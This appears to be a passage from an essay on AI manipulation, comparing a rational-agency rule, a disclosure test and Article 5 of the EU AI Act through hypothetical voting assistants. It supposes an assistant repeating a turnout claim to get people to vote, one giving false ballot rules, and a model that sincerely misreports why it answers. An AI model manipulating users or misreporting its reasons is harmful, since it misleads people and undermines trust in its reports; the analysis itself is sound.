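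To apply the rule about rational agency, we have to describe what happens in the reader's mind. Suppose a user believes Claude's one-word answer without thinking about it. We could say he responded sensibly to a source with a good record, which the constitution allows when his trust is sensitive to how reliable the source is. We could also say he responded automatically to a confident tone, and the answer bypassed his reason. Both descriptions may be true. Klenk argues similarly against defining manipulation as bypassing reason, because people often accept testimony without conscious deliberation, and this doesn't mean the speaker has manipulated them.

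The rule of thumb about disclosure avoids the problem because we can apply it without saying which method the reader used. If Ben's assistant told him, "I say this about every race because it gets people to vote," he would stop believing the claim. Ana would have no reason to change her mind if her assistant told her it had copied the figures from the latest polls.

But disclosure doesn't catch everything. An estate agent can bake cookies before a viewing to make the house smell homely, and Klenk notes that buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still be swayed. Websites that make it exhausting to cancel a subscription don't depend on secrecy either. The check also assumes that a system can accurately report why it produces its answers. If a message did well in a company's tests and training then built it into a model, the model might sincerely report that it was only being helpful.

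Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is narrower, because it prohibits practices rather than describing good conduct. It covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

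A regulator who applies this wording doesn't have to decide whether anyone's belief was well formed. The wording doesn't cover the honest assistant, however gullible Felix is, because that assistant uses no manipulative technique. But the regulator still faces other choices of the same kind. To determine what Ben would otherwise have done, she has to decide what he would have read instead. If he would have read the answer from Ana's assistant, he would have voted anyway, so the turnout assistant didn't change what he did. If he would have read nothing, he might have stayed at home. To judge whether harm is reasonably likely, she has to decide whether to count all the assistant's users or only those who trust it as Ben does.

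Because the Act requires significant harm, it also excludes much that the philosophical accounts include. Ben's assistant gave him a badly sourced belief and perhaps a reason to vote, and either would be hard to call a significant harm. A company would run a greater legal risk if its assistant told one candidate's supporters that late ballots count in a state where they don't. The regulator would then have to decide whether losing a vote is a significant harm.
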